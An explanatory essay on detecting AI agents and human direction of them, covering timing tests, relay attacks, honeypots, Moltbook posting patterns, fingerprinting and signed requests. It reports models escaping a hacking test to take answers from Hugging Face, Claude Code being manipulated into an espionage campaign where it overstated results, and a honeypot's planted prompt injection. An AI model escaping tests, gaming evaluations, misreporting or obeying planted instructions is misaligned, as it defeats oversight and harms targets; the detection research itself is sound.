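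Instructions given in advance take no time during the exchange. If an owner tells an agent to defend a certain company whenever anyone mentions it, the agent will do so within seconds and in its own words, even while the owner is asleep. Frequent tests can therefore limit how much a human writes during the exchange, but not what the owner tells the agent beforehand.

Xu and Li suggest that stricter and more frequent checks could help maintain participation. This is reasonable if participation means only that a model is taking part. But a time limit on every reply would reject agents whose owners had set them to reason for a minute before replying, and these may be the agents most useful to a serious forum.

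### Relay attacks in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem for decades. In the chess grandmaster problem, which Conway described in 1976, a novice plays two grandmasters by post. The novice sends each grandmaster's moves to the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other, and the novice is certain to win one game or draw both. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) traces the study of relay attacks from this example.

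In 1987, Desmedt and two colleagues applied the idea to security protocols and called it mafia fraud. Suppose an office door opens when it detects an employee's card. One thief holds a device against the door while an accomplice stands next to the employee in a café with a second device. The devices relay the door's challenge to the card and the card's correct response back to the door. Better encryption doesn't help, because every message is genuine and the thieves don't need to understand any of them. A researcher demonstrated such an attack over up to 50 meters, and others demonstrated one on British payment cards.

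The remedy for both problems is timing. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa (2015), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, explain that one can catch the go-between by fixing in advance when each grandmaster must respond and checking when the moves arrive. For the door, the equivalent is a *distance-bounding protocol*, which uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a response arrives a time Δt after the challenge, the distance *d* to whoever produced it satisfies

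*d* ≤ *c* × Δt / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal has to go both ways. A door that accepts only cards within 3 meters must receive the response within 20 nanoseconds, plus the card's known processing time. A relay over 50 meters adds at least 333 nanoseconds, so the door can detect it.

For this to work, the card must take almost no time to compute its response, and always the same time. Protocols of this type use challenges and responses of a single bit each. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a card that needs 100 milliseconds, with a variation of 0.1%. That variation is a tenth of a millisecond, which corresponds to an error of about 15 kilometers by the formula above. (They give 30,000 kilometers, apparently because of a slip in the units.)

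Reverse CAPTCHAs also rely on timing, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Avoine and colleagues compare the two. The formula shows why a time limit set for a language model can't detect a relay. In the 7.1 seconds that aCAPTCHA's agent typically took, light could reach a point over a million kilometers away, nearly three times as far as the Moon, and return. Even in BOTCHA's basic limit of half a second, light could travel 75,000 kilometers each way. A relay to a model in any data center on Earth adds a fraction of a second, which the ordinary variation in the model's response time would hide.

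Even if a verifier could detect relays, it would have to allow them, because most genuine agents use them. These agents are programs that run on one computer and send their text to a model on another, often in a different country.

### When the helper is willing

In mafia fraud, the employee in the café does not know what is happening. A directed agent is closer to *terrorist fraud*, the technical term for an attack in which the card's owner knowingly helps someone else open the door. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) places this between mafia fraud and handing over the key. The definition has to exclude handing over the key because no protocol could prevent that. The paper distinguishes the two by what happens if the accomplice later tries to open the door alone.

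Bussard and Bagga, in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* (2005), proposed a remedy that makes helping as costly as handing over the key. It works as follows:

1. The owner has a permanent private key, *x*. For each session, the owner's device picks a random number *k* and computes a second number, *e*, so that *k* and *e* add up to *x*. (The addition is modular, meaning that it wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock.)
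2. The device commits to every bit of *k* and *e*, which means that it sends a sealed version of each bit that it can't alter later.
3. In each fast round, the door asks at random for the next bit of either *k* or *e*, and the device must answer within nanoseconds.
4. The device opens the seals on the bits it has sent, and proves that *k* and *e* belong to the owner's real key without revealing it.

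For example, if *x* is 11 and *k* is 4, then *e* is 7. The door receives only one of the two bits in each round, which isn't enough to work out *x*. But an accomplice standing at the door doesn't know which bit it will request and has no time to consult the distant owner. To be sure of passing even once, the accomplice needs all of *k* and all of *e*, and anyone who has both can add them to get the permanent key and pose as the owner from then on.

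This works only if the owner would refuse to give up the key. Bussard and Bagga explicitly assume that the key is too valuable to reveal to anyone. Avoine and colleagues report that other researchers later found a way to recover the key from this protocol, but many later designs use the same principle.

A test can deter people from helping others pass if helping exposes the means to pass future tests. This doesn't carry over to reverse CAPTCHAs, because passing one requires an ability that anyone can buy, not a secret. When a model answers a question for a human, it reveals only the answer. The human may not be able to pass the next test alone, but they can rent the model again for a fraction of a cent.

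A service could require each agent to hold a valuable secret, such as a key that signs its answers and is linked to its reputation or to a deposit of money. This might discourage owners from renting out their agents to strangers, but it wouldn't discourage an owner from directing their own agent, since the owner probably created the key and loses nothing by knowing it.

Directing an agent also differs from a relay attack in a more basic way, because the agent takes the test itself and there is no relay to detect. A distance-bounding protocol establishes that the right card is at the door, but it was not designed to establish whether the cardholder came by choice or because someone phoned and told them to. Likewise, an agent can take its own test and then follow a human's orders.

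Bussard and Bagga mention one older method that stops a willing helper, which is to put the device in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals while the device answers. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be sealed hardware that runs a known program and accepts no outside messages. But isolation during the test blocks only live help, and the agent would still have any instructions its owner gave it beforehand.

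### When direction is legitimate

Many services don't object to agents directed by humans. Xu and Li want to admit agents that act on users' behalf, and they list PayPal, Shopify and GitHub among the services that already offer access to agents. A shop wants a customer behind each order. If an agent bought things without anyone's instructions, its owner would probably ask for a refund.

The value of a pass therefore depends on whether the service needs to know only that the visitor is an agent, or also that no human is directing it. In the worked example, a shop that accepts any agent would be right about 99.99% of the visitors who pass, but a researcher who assumed the same visitors were acting without human direction would be right about only 55.5% of them.

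WBUR distinguishes "autonomous" from "agentic" AI by whether a human is directing it. The distinction is useful, but direction is a matter of degree, and different services will object to different degrees of it. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical forum that accepts only replies sent within 15 seconds of a new message.

| What the human does | Who writes the words? | Would a 15-second limit on replies prevent it? |
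|---|---|---|
| Describes a personality once, then leaves | The agent | No |
| Gives a standing instruction, such as a view to defend | The agent | No |
| Chooses a position for each reply | The agent | No, if the choice is simple |
| Supplies finished text in advance | The human | Partly, since the agent must adapt it to the new message |
| Dictates each reply as the conversation goes on | The human | Yes, unless the reply is only a few words long |

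A researcher who studies how AI systems write might accept the cases in the first three rows, since a model still produces the wording. A researcher who studies what opinions AI systems form could accept only the first row, and perhaps not even that. A forum worried about propaganda should care most about the second row, because one person can give the same standing instruction to a thousand agents. Limiting the number of agents per owner would address that problem better than any reading test, if the forum can identify the owners.

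## Response speed as evidence in computer attacks

The owner of a computer under attack cannot require an intruder to take a test, as a forum can before admitting a new member, and the intruder may want to hide what it is. But the owner can see the intruder's commands and the time between them, and can leave things for the intruder to find. Security researchers have used both methods to look for AI agents among attackers.

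### A decoy with instructions for language models

A *honeypot* is a decoy server that looks poorly protected and records what intruders do on it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one they built at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems. Their honeypot imitates a server that people log in to remotely to type commands. To attract attackers, they gave it sensitive-looking web addresses, listed it on search engines popular with hackers, and ran it from ten internet addresses in various countries.

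They also planted instructions for language models in the login greeting, the replies to common commands and some files. This technique, called *prompt injection*, places text where a model will read it, to make the model do something its user never asked for. One notice mentions a secret command, "cat8193", whose key is the name of the first US president. An intruder that sends "cat8193 /Washington" has understood the notice and acted on it. The server then asks for a poem about the intruder's purpose and goals, which they hope will lead an agent to reveal its owner's instructions.

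An ordinary script ignores such a notice because nobody wrote a rule for it. A person could follow it, however, out of curiosity or to pass for a model. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* acknowledges this even for a question as simple as what sound cats make, and relies on response time to separate models from people. Each signal therefore covers a weakness in the other:

| | Responds within about 1.5 seconds | Takes longer |
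|---|---|---|
| Follows the planted instruction | Probably an agent | A slow agent or a person |
| Ignores it | A script, or an agent that resists such instructions | A person, a slow script or a slow agent |

Only the top left cell identifies an agent. The instruction must also be new to the intruder, since anyone who has read the paper could write a script that immediately sends "cat8193 /Washington".

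### The 1.5-second cutoff

Reworr and Volkov based the cutoff on two sets of measurements. They tested their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that planted instructions made little difference to response times. They also found that about 96% of interactions on the live honeypot took less than 1.5 seconds. Nearly all of those came from scripts, so the second figure is weak evidence of how quickly language models respond.

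They report no trial with people, but this hardly matters because an average typist needs more than four seconds to type the 19 characters of the secret command, not counting the time to read the notice.

The cutoff is a bigger problem for agents. The agent in the aCAPTCHA trial typically took 7.1 seconds, and many current models take longer. An attacker can also add delays to an agent's responses. Reworr's follow-up post, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, argues that delays would make agents less useful for mass hacking because each target would take longer. This is only partly convincing, since an attacker can work on many targets at once. However, a slow agent that followed the planted instruction would still count as a suspect.

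*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, includes interviews with three experts, all of whom doubted that timing could be the main sign of such a system. One recalled that defenders used to recognize automated tools by the perfectly regular timing of their actions, until attackers began to randomize it.

### What the honeypot caught

The 2024 paper covered the project's first few weeks. Reworr's post gave totals after three months, and the public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has figures up to December 2025.

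| Period | Interactions | Followed a planted instruction | Also responded fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks, to October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | Not reported |
| First three months | 7,584,034 | 8 | 1 |
| Up to December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The 14 "potential AI agents" on the dashboard are attempts, not separate attackers. They came from seven internet addresses, and ten of the attempts came from three of those addresses.

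The post describes two sessions in which an intruder followed the planted instruction. In one, the intruder averaged 1.6 seconds per command, which counted as a pass, so the cutoff was evidently approximate. In the other, the intruder often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr thought this was probably a person who happened to comply, though possibly a slow agent. A slow agent would be a much more natural explanation now.

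If one interaction in a million triggered the trap by accident, there would be about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 suspects on the dashboard. Reworr planned to measure how often the method was right but had not yet done so. The three fast cases are harder to explain as accidents, although some could have been researchers testing their own agents on a honeypot they had read about.

The counts are even weaker evidence that agents are rare among attackers. After the first three months, the honeypot recorded nine million more interactions but only six more suspected agents, so the rate fell slightly even though agents became far more common that year. One likely reason is that developers now train models to resist planted instructions. Capable attackers may also have had no interest in a weak server with nothing valuable on it.

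### Traps that don't need obedience

Reworr has since helped design a replacement. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require a visitor to do something revealing to get what it came for. One service releases passwords and keys only to a visitor that first submits a written record of its intended change. An AI agent can refuse an instruction hidden in a greeting, but it has to write the record to get the keys.

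Models differ in how they word and organize such a record and in what details they include. A classifier compares the text with samples from 15 known models and picks the closest match. The services also ask the visitor to name its model as it connects, and many agents do. Using both kinds of evidence, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time on two of the traps. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify them.

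They also identified the *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs with four candidates. Part of this evidence is timing, since a trap can hold a request open and measure how long the harness waits before giving up. The defender uses this time to tell one program from another, without comparing it to human speed.

The method works best when the defender already knows that a model is involved. The text classifier always picks the closest known model, so it would assign one even to a record that a person had typed. The method also identifies what is carrying out the attack, not who launched it, so two groups using the same model and harness would look much alike.

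In *AI agent at the wheel* (2026), Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig describes an intrusion on May 10, 2026, and tries to identify an agent without any planted text. He accepts that speed and parallel activity are common to agents and sophisticated scripts, and argues that the important difference is whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack. The commands reused details from earlier replies and marked off their output in a way that only another program would need. They also included a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do."

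The comment is weak evidence because programmers often leave comments in scripts. Clark concedes that a script with enough rules could also reuse earlier replies, so his case depends on all the signs appearing together. He also argues that the pace rules out a person, but someone pasting in prepared commands could have kept up with the main phase, which consisted of eight short sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 16 seconds.

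### The espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-known claim based on the speed of an attack came from Anthropic, which could observe much more than a honeypot can record. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

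According to the report, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work at "physically impossible request rates". At the peak, it made thousands of requests, sustaining several per second. Anthropic concludes that this pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

The shorter account that Anthropic published alongside the report originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is at least hundreds of times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person to choose and type each request. But ordinary scanning software is at least as fast, and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which Claude operated. The rate therefore proves automation, but Anthropic needed its own records of what Claude had done to show that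 a model was choosing the steps.

People were in charge throughout. They selected the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Claude then worked alone until it reached a major step, such as moving from examining a target to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further, or deciding which data to take. At those points, it reported to a human operator and waited for approval. Anthropic estimates that operators made perhaps four to six such decisions per target.

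The operator spent little time on approvals. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator accounted for around 3% to 5% of the working time in both. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort higher, at 10% to 20%, probably because that estimate includes setting up each campaign.

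A target that timed every request would have had little chance of noticing the human operators. It would have seen a great many requests too close together for human thought, and perhaps half a dozen pauses of several minutes. A slow tool or an overloaded server could explain those pauses equally well. Anthropic knew about the operators because it could see how they used Claude, including what they told it and when they let it continue.

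### Doubts about the evidence

Several security specialists questioned how much the report had established. The researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, who criticized the report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Beaumont added that the techniques were all standard and that existing tools could detect them.

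Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, because some outsiders could check the indicators, but the public still could not.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often humans had to intervene. Sharing internet addresses does not provide that information.

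The figure of 80% to 90% isn't enough to answer this question either. Anthropic says it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't explain the calculation. If the company mainly counted requests, Claude's share would be high whatever the humans were doing, because a program sends far more requests than a person. One human approval to break into a company would barely change the total, even though the later steps depend on it.

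Klein described a larger human role than the percentage suggests. He told CyberScoop that people built the software that coordinated Claude's work, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, but said that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

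In July 2026, an intrusion that no person had ordered left similar evidence of automation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the intruder was its own models. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and gone looking for the answers, which Hugging Face stored. Both this intrusion and the earlier one ran at machine speed, even though people had approved each major step of the earlier one.

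## Looking for human direction in activity over days

A timed test gives a verifier a few seconds of evidence, and a log of one intrusion gives it a few hours. A forum has a much longer record because it stores the time of every post an account has made. Several researchers have searched such records for human direction. They reason that an agent left alone should keep to its schedule, while a person's instructions will make it post at irregular times.

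### Measuring regularity

The usual measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Dividing by the mean makes an account that posts every hour comparable with one that posts every day.

Suppose that two accounts each post five times in two hours:

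| Gaps between posts (minutes) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 31, 31 | 30 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 2, 3, 5, 110 | 30 | 46.2 | 1.5 |

The first account looks like a program on a half-hour timer. The second posted four times in ten minutes and then not again for nearly two hours. Events that happen at random at a constant average rate have a coefficient of about 1, so a much higher value means posts come in bursts. The coefficient describes only the timing, so a researcher still has to work out what caused it.

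### Irregular posting as a sign of a person

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) applied this measure to Moltbook's first two weeks. Agents there typically ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals, a cycle called the heartbeat. Each time, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. Li gives the interval as four hours or more and argues that an agent following it should post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment.

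Li counted an account as autonomous if its coefficient was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1.0. Li calculated the coefficient from posts, not comments, because agents often comment in reaction to something rather than on a schedule. The calculation also required at least five posts, which excluded most accounts.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of those classified | Share of all accounts |
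|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The paper's main conclusion is that people were behind most of the stories that made Moltbook famous. Li looked for the first account to raise each of six popular topics. Three (AI consciousness, a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency promotion) began with accounts above 1.0, and none began with an account below 0.5.

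That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Li could calculate a coefficient for only four of the six originators. Few of the classified accounts have a coefficient below 0.5, so there is about a 51% chance that four picked at random would include none of them.

A fourth topic, manifestos against humanity, began with an account at 0.88, in the unclear range. Li still attributes the manifestos to people, because they fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the site went offline and came back. But posts about "my human" also fell almost fourfold, which Li explains as the result of a disruption to the topics that Moltbook's instructions suggested. A fall in prevalence is therefore not enough to show that a human wrote the posts.

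### What the cut-offs would misclassify

An agent that wakes at perfectly regular intervals can still miss the 0.5 cut-off, since it may choose not to post every time. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). (This calculation is not in the paper.) An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which is "unclear". To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes, so the method favors agents that post whether or not they have anything to add.

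A script that posts the same advertisement every hour scores close to 0 and counts as autonomous, as does an agent that publishes its owner's finished text from a queue. Li argues that regular timing is hard to fake because someone would have to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts. But a week at that pace is only 42 posts, which an owner could write in an afternoon and schedule. Li acknowledges in the paper's limitations that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts.

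The accounts labeled autonomous don't fit the supposed schedule very well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours has only six chances a day to post. Most must have been following a faster timer, which either an agent or a script could have used.

### Checks against content, owners and an outage

Li looked for other evidence that should agree with the timing, first searching posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, announcements that a task was finished, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. Li also examined the owners' X accounts, including their follower counts. Neither kind of evidence was significantly associated with regularity. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both cases.

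Li interprets this as a sign that timing, content and ownership measure separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise something on a regular schedule. But the checks were meant to show that irregular timing reflects human involvement, and they did not.

The method's main support is therefore a natural experiment, an event that the researcher did not arrange but that should affect the groups differently. Moltbook went offline after a security breach and reset the agents' credentials, so owners had to reconnect them by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

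An early return is better evidence of an attentive owner than of a directed agent, since someone might reconnect an agent within the hour and then let it choose every post. Li also reports a result that points the other way. Only 9.2% of active accounts looked autonomous before the shutdown, but 47.9% did in the days just after it. Li attributes the rise to agents on a heartbeat, which "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. That explanation can't be right if all the credentials had been reset, and the first explanation fails if some weren't.

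More seriously, the outage itself makes accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the outage, which Li puts at 44 hours. With 20 ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours, its coefficient is 1.4, so Li would count it as human-influenced. Li reports dropping gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would have this long gap, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

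Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li's start and end times, 17:35 on January 31 and 13:25 on February 3, are almost 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. Li finished the paper within three weeks of first collecting data, relied heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Irregular accounts that are too fast for people

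Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used the same coefficient on Moltbook and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still active at the end of their 40-day collection, 99 were irregular by their standard. But the median gap between actions was below four minutes for these accounts, and below one minute for many of them.

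Zerhoudi and colleagues see the timing of the accounts' actions as clear evidence of automation. Of the 545,833 gaps they measured between actions, 26% were shorter than a second. The accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, as a program does when it sends work in batches.

| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 days, to February 10 | 40 days, to March 9 |
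| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that remained |
| Actions counted | Posts only | Posts and comments |
| Cut-off for irregular | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |
| Share that was irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Interpretation | A person prompts the agent | A program works in batches |

The result for the 100 busiest accounts doesn't refute Li's figure for posts, because the studies measured different things. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, without fail and without prompting, and leaves three comments a few seconds apart. Two gaps of a few seconds are then followed by one of nearly four hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.4. Li avoided this problem by leaving out comments. The result for the busiest accounts does show that irregular timing can come from a machine.

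Changes to the site can also make an agent's activity less regular. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the default heartbeat as 30 minutes, not four hours. They identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions for agents during their study, and one redesign of the heartbeat halved the number of posts per day after March 1. An agent that followed each version in turn would look less regular over the whole period than over either part.

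Very fast posting doesn't prove that an account is run by an agent either. The busiest account took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. A language model typically needs longer than that to write one token, so the account must have prepared its text beforehand, run many copies of a model at once, or used no model at all. The timestamps are consistent with all three, and a person could have ordered all the actions.

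Comparing accounts may reveal more about who controls them. Li found four accounts that made 131,399 comments between them, nearly all on February 5. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four. The timing strongly suggests some common control, but their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, and Li acknowledges that this is evidence against a single operator.

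### The eudaemon_0 record

The well-documented Moltbook account eudaemon_0 shows how much timing can establish about an individual agent. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that it joined on January 29 and made 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days. Of the gaps between its comments, 48% were under five seconds and 19% were under one second. In one case, comments of 704 and 763 characters arrived less than a millisecond apart.

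Nobody could have typed eudaemon_0's comments as they appeared, but the account is irregular by the standard of Zerhoudi and colleagues. The comments arrived every 143 seconds on average, and if nearly half the gaps were under five seconds, the coefficient of variation must be at least 0.9.

Lewis lists several ordinary reasons why an independent agent might act off schedule. Someone may mention it, which can trigger it early. The site may limit its requests and make it try again later. Its owner's laptop may shut down, or its owner may run out of paid text tokens. Lewis concludes that "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." The claim about irregularity is right, but the claim about regularity is too strong, because regular timing can establish only that a program controls when the posts appear.

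Lewis also claims that the account's timing rules out "human puppeteering". The timing does rule out a person typing each comment, but not a person deciding what the agent should write about. eudaemon_0 posted mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its work for its owner was to build a security tool for agents. The gaps between comments would look the same whether the owner told it to promote that subject or it picked the subject up from its work.

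Moltbook later briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a test meant to verify that it was an AI. Lewis suggests that the agent's own security precautions could have caused the failure. eudaemon_0 had recommended that agents read Moltbook through a separate helper that has no passwords and passes on only summaries. An agent set up this way might never see a puzzle hidden in the site's content. If that happened here, eudaemon_0's precautions made it fail the test despite unusually strong evidence that the account was automated.

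### Behavior during a single visit

A website where visitors click and scroll through pages can record much more than posting times. *Behavioral fingerprinting* identifies a visitor by how it moves the pointer, scrolls, types and pauses. Researchers record many visits from known people and programs, then train a program called a classifier to learn which patterns go with which kind of visitor.

Xu and Li tested this as the second part of Proof-of-Agentness. They recorded 720 visits to a copy of a shopping site, where each visitor had to put certain products in a cart. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, scripts made 432, and agents made 216. Four classifiers used up to 40 features of each visit, such as the number of clicks, the order of actions and the pauses between them. Xu and Li trained the classifiers on two of the three shopping tasks at a time and tested them on the third.

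The best classifier labeled all 600 test visits correctly, and the four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. All the mistakes confused scripts with agents. The two weakest classifiers each mistook 46 or 47 script visits for agent visits, which matters to a service that wants to keep scripts out.

The perfect score on people is less impressive, because the test set contained only 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if those visits were independent, getting all 24 right would be compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. They weren't independent, since each person made six visits and probably browsed similarly each time.

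The agents were no faster than the people. From first request to last, a typical human visit lasted 39 seconds and a typical agent visit lasted 44. The median pause between requests was 0.6 seconds for people and 3.2 seconds for agents, which had to consult a model before acting. A rule that treated quick visitors as agents would have failed here. Xu and Li call these request timings unreliable because they are "easy to alter", and any script can add a three-second pause.

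Larger studies support the finding that today's agents browse differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared 56 students with seven browsing agents, each tested in 1,000 trials. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. They caution that future agents may behave more like people.

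Agent software can sometimes be recognized without observing its behavior. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguished six web agents from people and from one another using technical details of single requests, such as how the browser sets up an encrypted connection. Measures that agents took to avoid detection often made them easier to spot. But these details come from the software and its computer, so they would be the same whether or not the owner was directing the agent.

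### What changes when the instructions change

Two other fingerprinting studies provide evidence on whether human direction affects behavior, although neither was designed to test this. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same written task 30 times each. Claude's requests were steady from one run to the next. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests with long pauses between them, and seven of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds, far longer than the others.

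Every run used the same human instructions, so they cannot explain why some agents' timing was steadier than others'. Kang and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to how each agent is designed. The agents' pauses lasted seconds or minutes, not the hours between Moltbook posts, but the result is still a reason not to treat irregular timing as a sign of human direction.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 language models was operating a browser. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's visits that the classifier attributes to that model with the share of those attributions that are correct. The highest score for any model was 96%, and the average over four sets of tasks was 75%. Timing was the most useful evidence. Adding random delays between actions reduced the score sharply, but retraining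 the classifier on delayed visits largely restored it.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, the classifier's F1 score on one set of shopping tasks fell from 92% to 44%. Training it on visits made under the new instructions raised the score to 96%. An owner's instructions can therefore visibly change how an agent behaves. A classifier might conceivably learn to recognize those changes, but it would need examples of agents under different kinds of direction, and the researchers trained theirs only to identify the model.

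Their classifier's average F1 score was only 27% after ten actions and 72% after a hundred, so it needs a fairly long visit. A classifier trained on one harness performed little better than chance on another, so an ordinary software change could look like a change of control.

Fingerprinting might be most useful for noticing when an owner takes over by hand. If an agent passes a test and its owner then uses the same browser, the pointer movements and typing should start to look like a person's. None of these studies tested a handover partway through a visit. The method also would not work on a site like Moltbook, where agents post through an API and there are no pointer movements to track.

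### No test against known direction

None of these studies tested its method on both agents known to be directed by a person and agents known to be acting independently. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, Zerhoudi and colleagues had none either, and Lewis inferred automation from the record itself. In the fingerprinting studies, the researchers knew who or what made each visit, but their categories were people, scripts, and particular agents or models. Every agent was carrying out a task the researchers had written.

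Without known cases, nobody can turn Li's 54.8% into an estimate of how many accounts people directed. Suppose that the cut-off catches 80% of directed accounts. If it also wrongly flags 30% of independent ones, then about half of the classified accounts were directed. If it wrongly flags 50%, only about 16% were. (These error rates are invented, but nothing in the paper excludes either pair.)

Li proposes an experiment in which the researchers know which agents people are prompting. They could give identical agents to a few hundred owners. Some owners would leave their agents alone, some would give a standing instruction, and others would dictate posts, either as they thought of them or through a scheduled queue. Two weeks of timestamps would show how often each group crosses the cut-offs. The timing method would probably detect some owners who dictate posts as they think of them. It would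 be much less likely to detect a standing instruction, because the agent would carry it out on the same heartbeat as everything else.

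## Signed identity, sealed hardware and proofs of model output

Response times and activity records are indirect evidence, because the verifier has to infer what produced them. A visitor can supply more direct evidence. The company that runs an agent can sign the agent's requests, a processor can attest which program it is running, and a model provider can prove that its model produced a text. These methods don't require the agent to answer faster than a human, so an agent that reasons for three minutes can use them too.

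### Signing a web request

Websites have long recognized bots by the name a program sends and by its internet address. Any program can copy the name, and cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. Web Bot Auth instead uses a digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

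Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the standard, describe the procedure:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, usually at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is contacting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
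3. The software sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature.

A successful check shows that someone who holds the company's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. When the key is on a well-known company's website, the check does identify the company vouching for the traffic. But anyone can get a new identity by registering a domain, and the protocol is not designed to prevent that.

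The site must trust the company to protect its private key and to use it only for its own agents. If someone steals the key, the company can only remove the public key from its website. Other sites will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public key, which could take a day in the draft's example.

The standard also doesn't require the signature to cover the text of a post. If it doesn't, someone who captures a signed request, perhaps at a server that relays traffic, could reuse the signature on the same site with different text until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A forum can prevent this substitution by requiring agents to sign a hash of the post as well.

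### Who is behind a signed request

A valid signature is no evidence of how a request was written. As with other credentials, a script or a person with the key can use it just as an AI agent would. Meunier and Major count any program that sends properly signed requests as an agent, and one of their examples is curl, a command-line tool with no language model.

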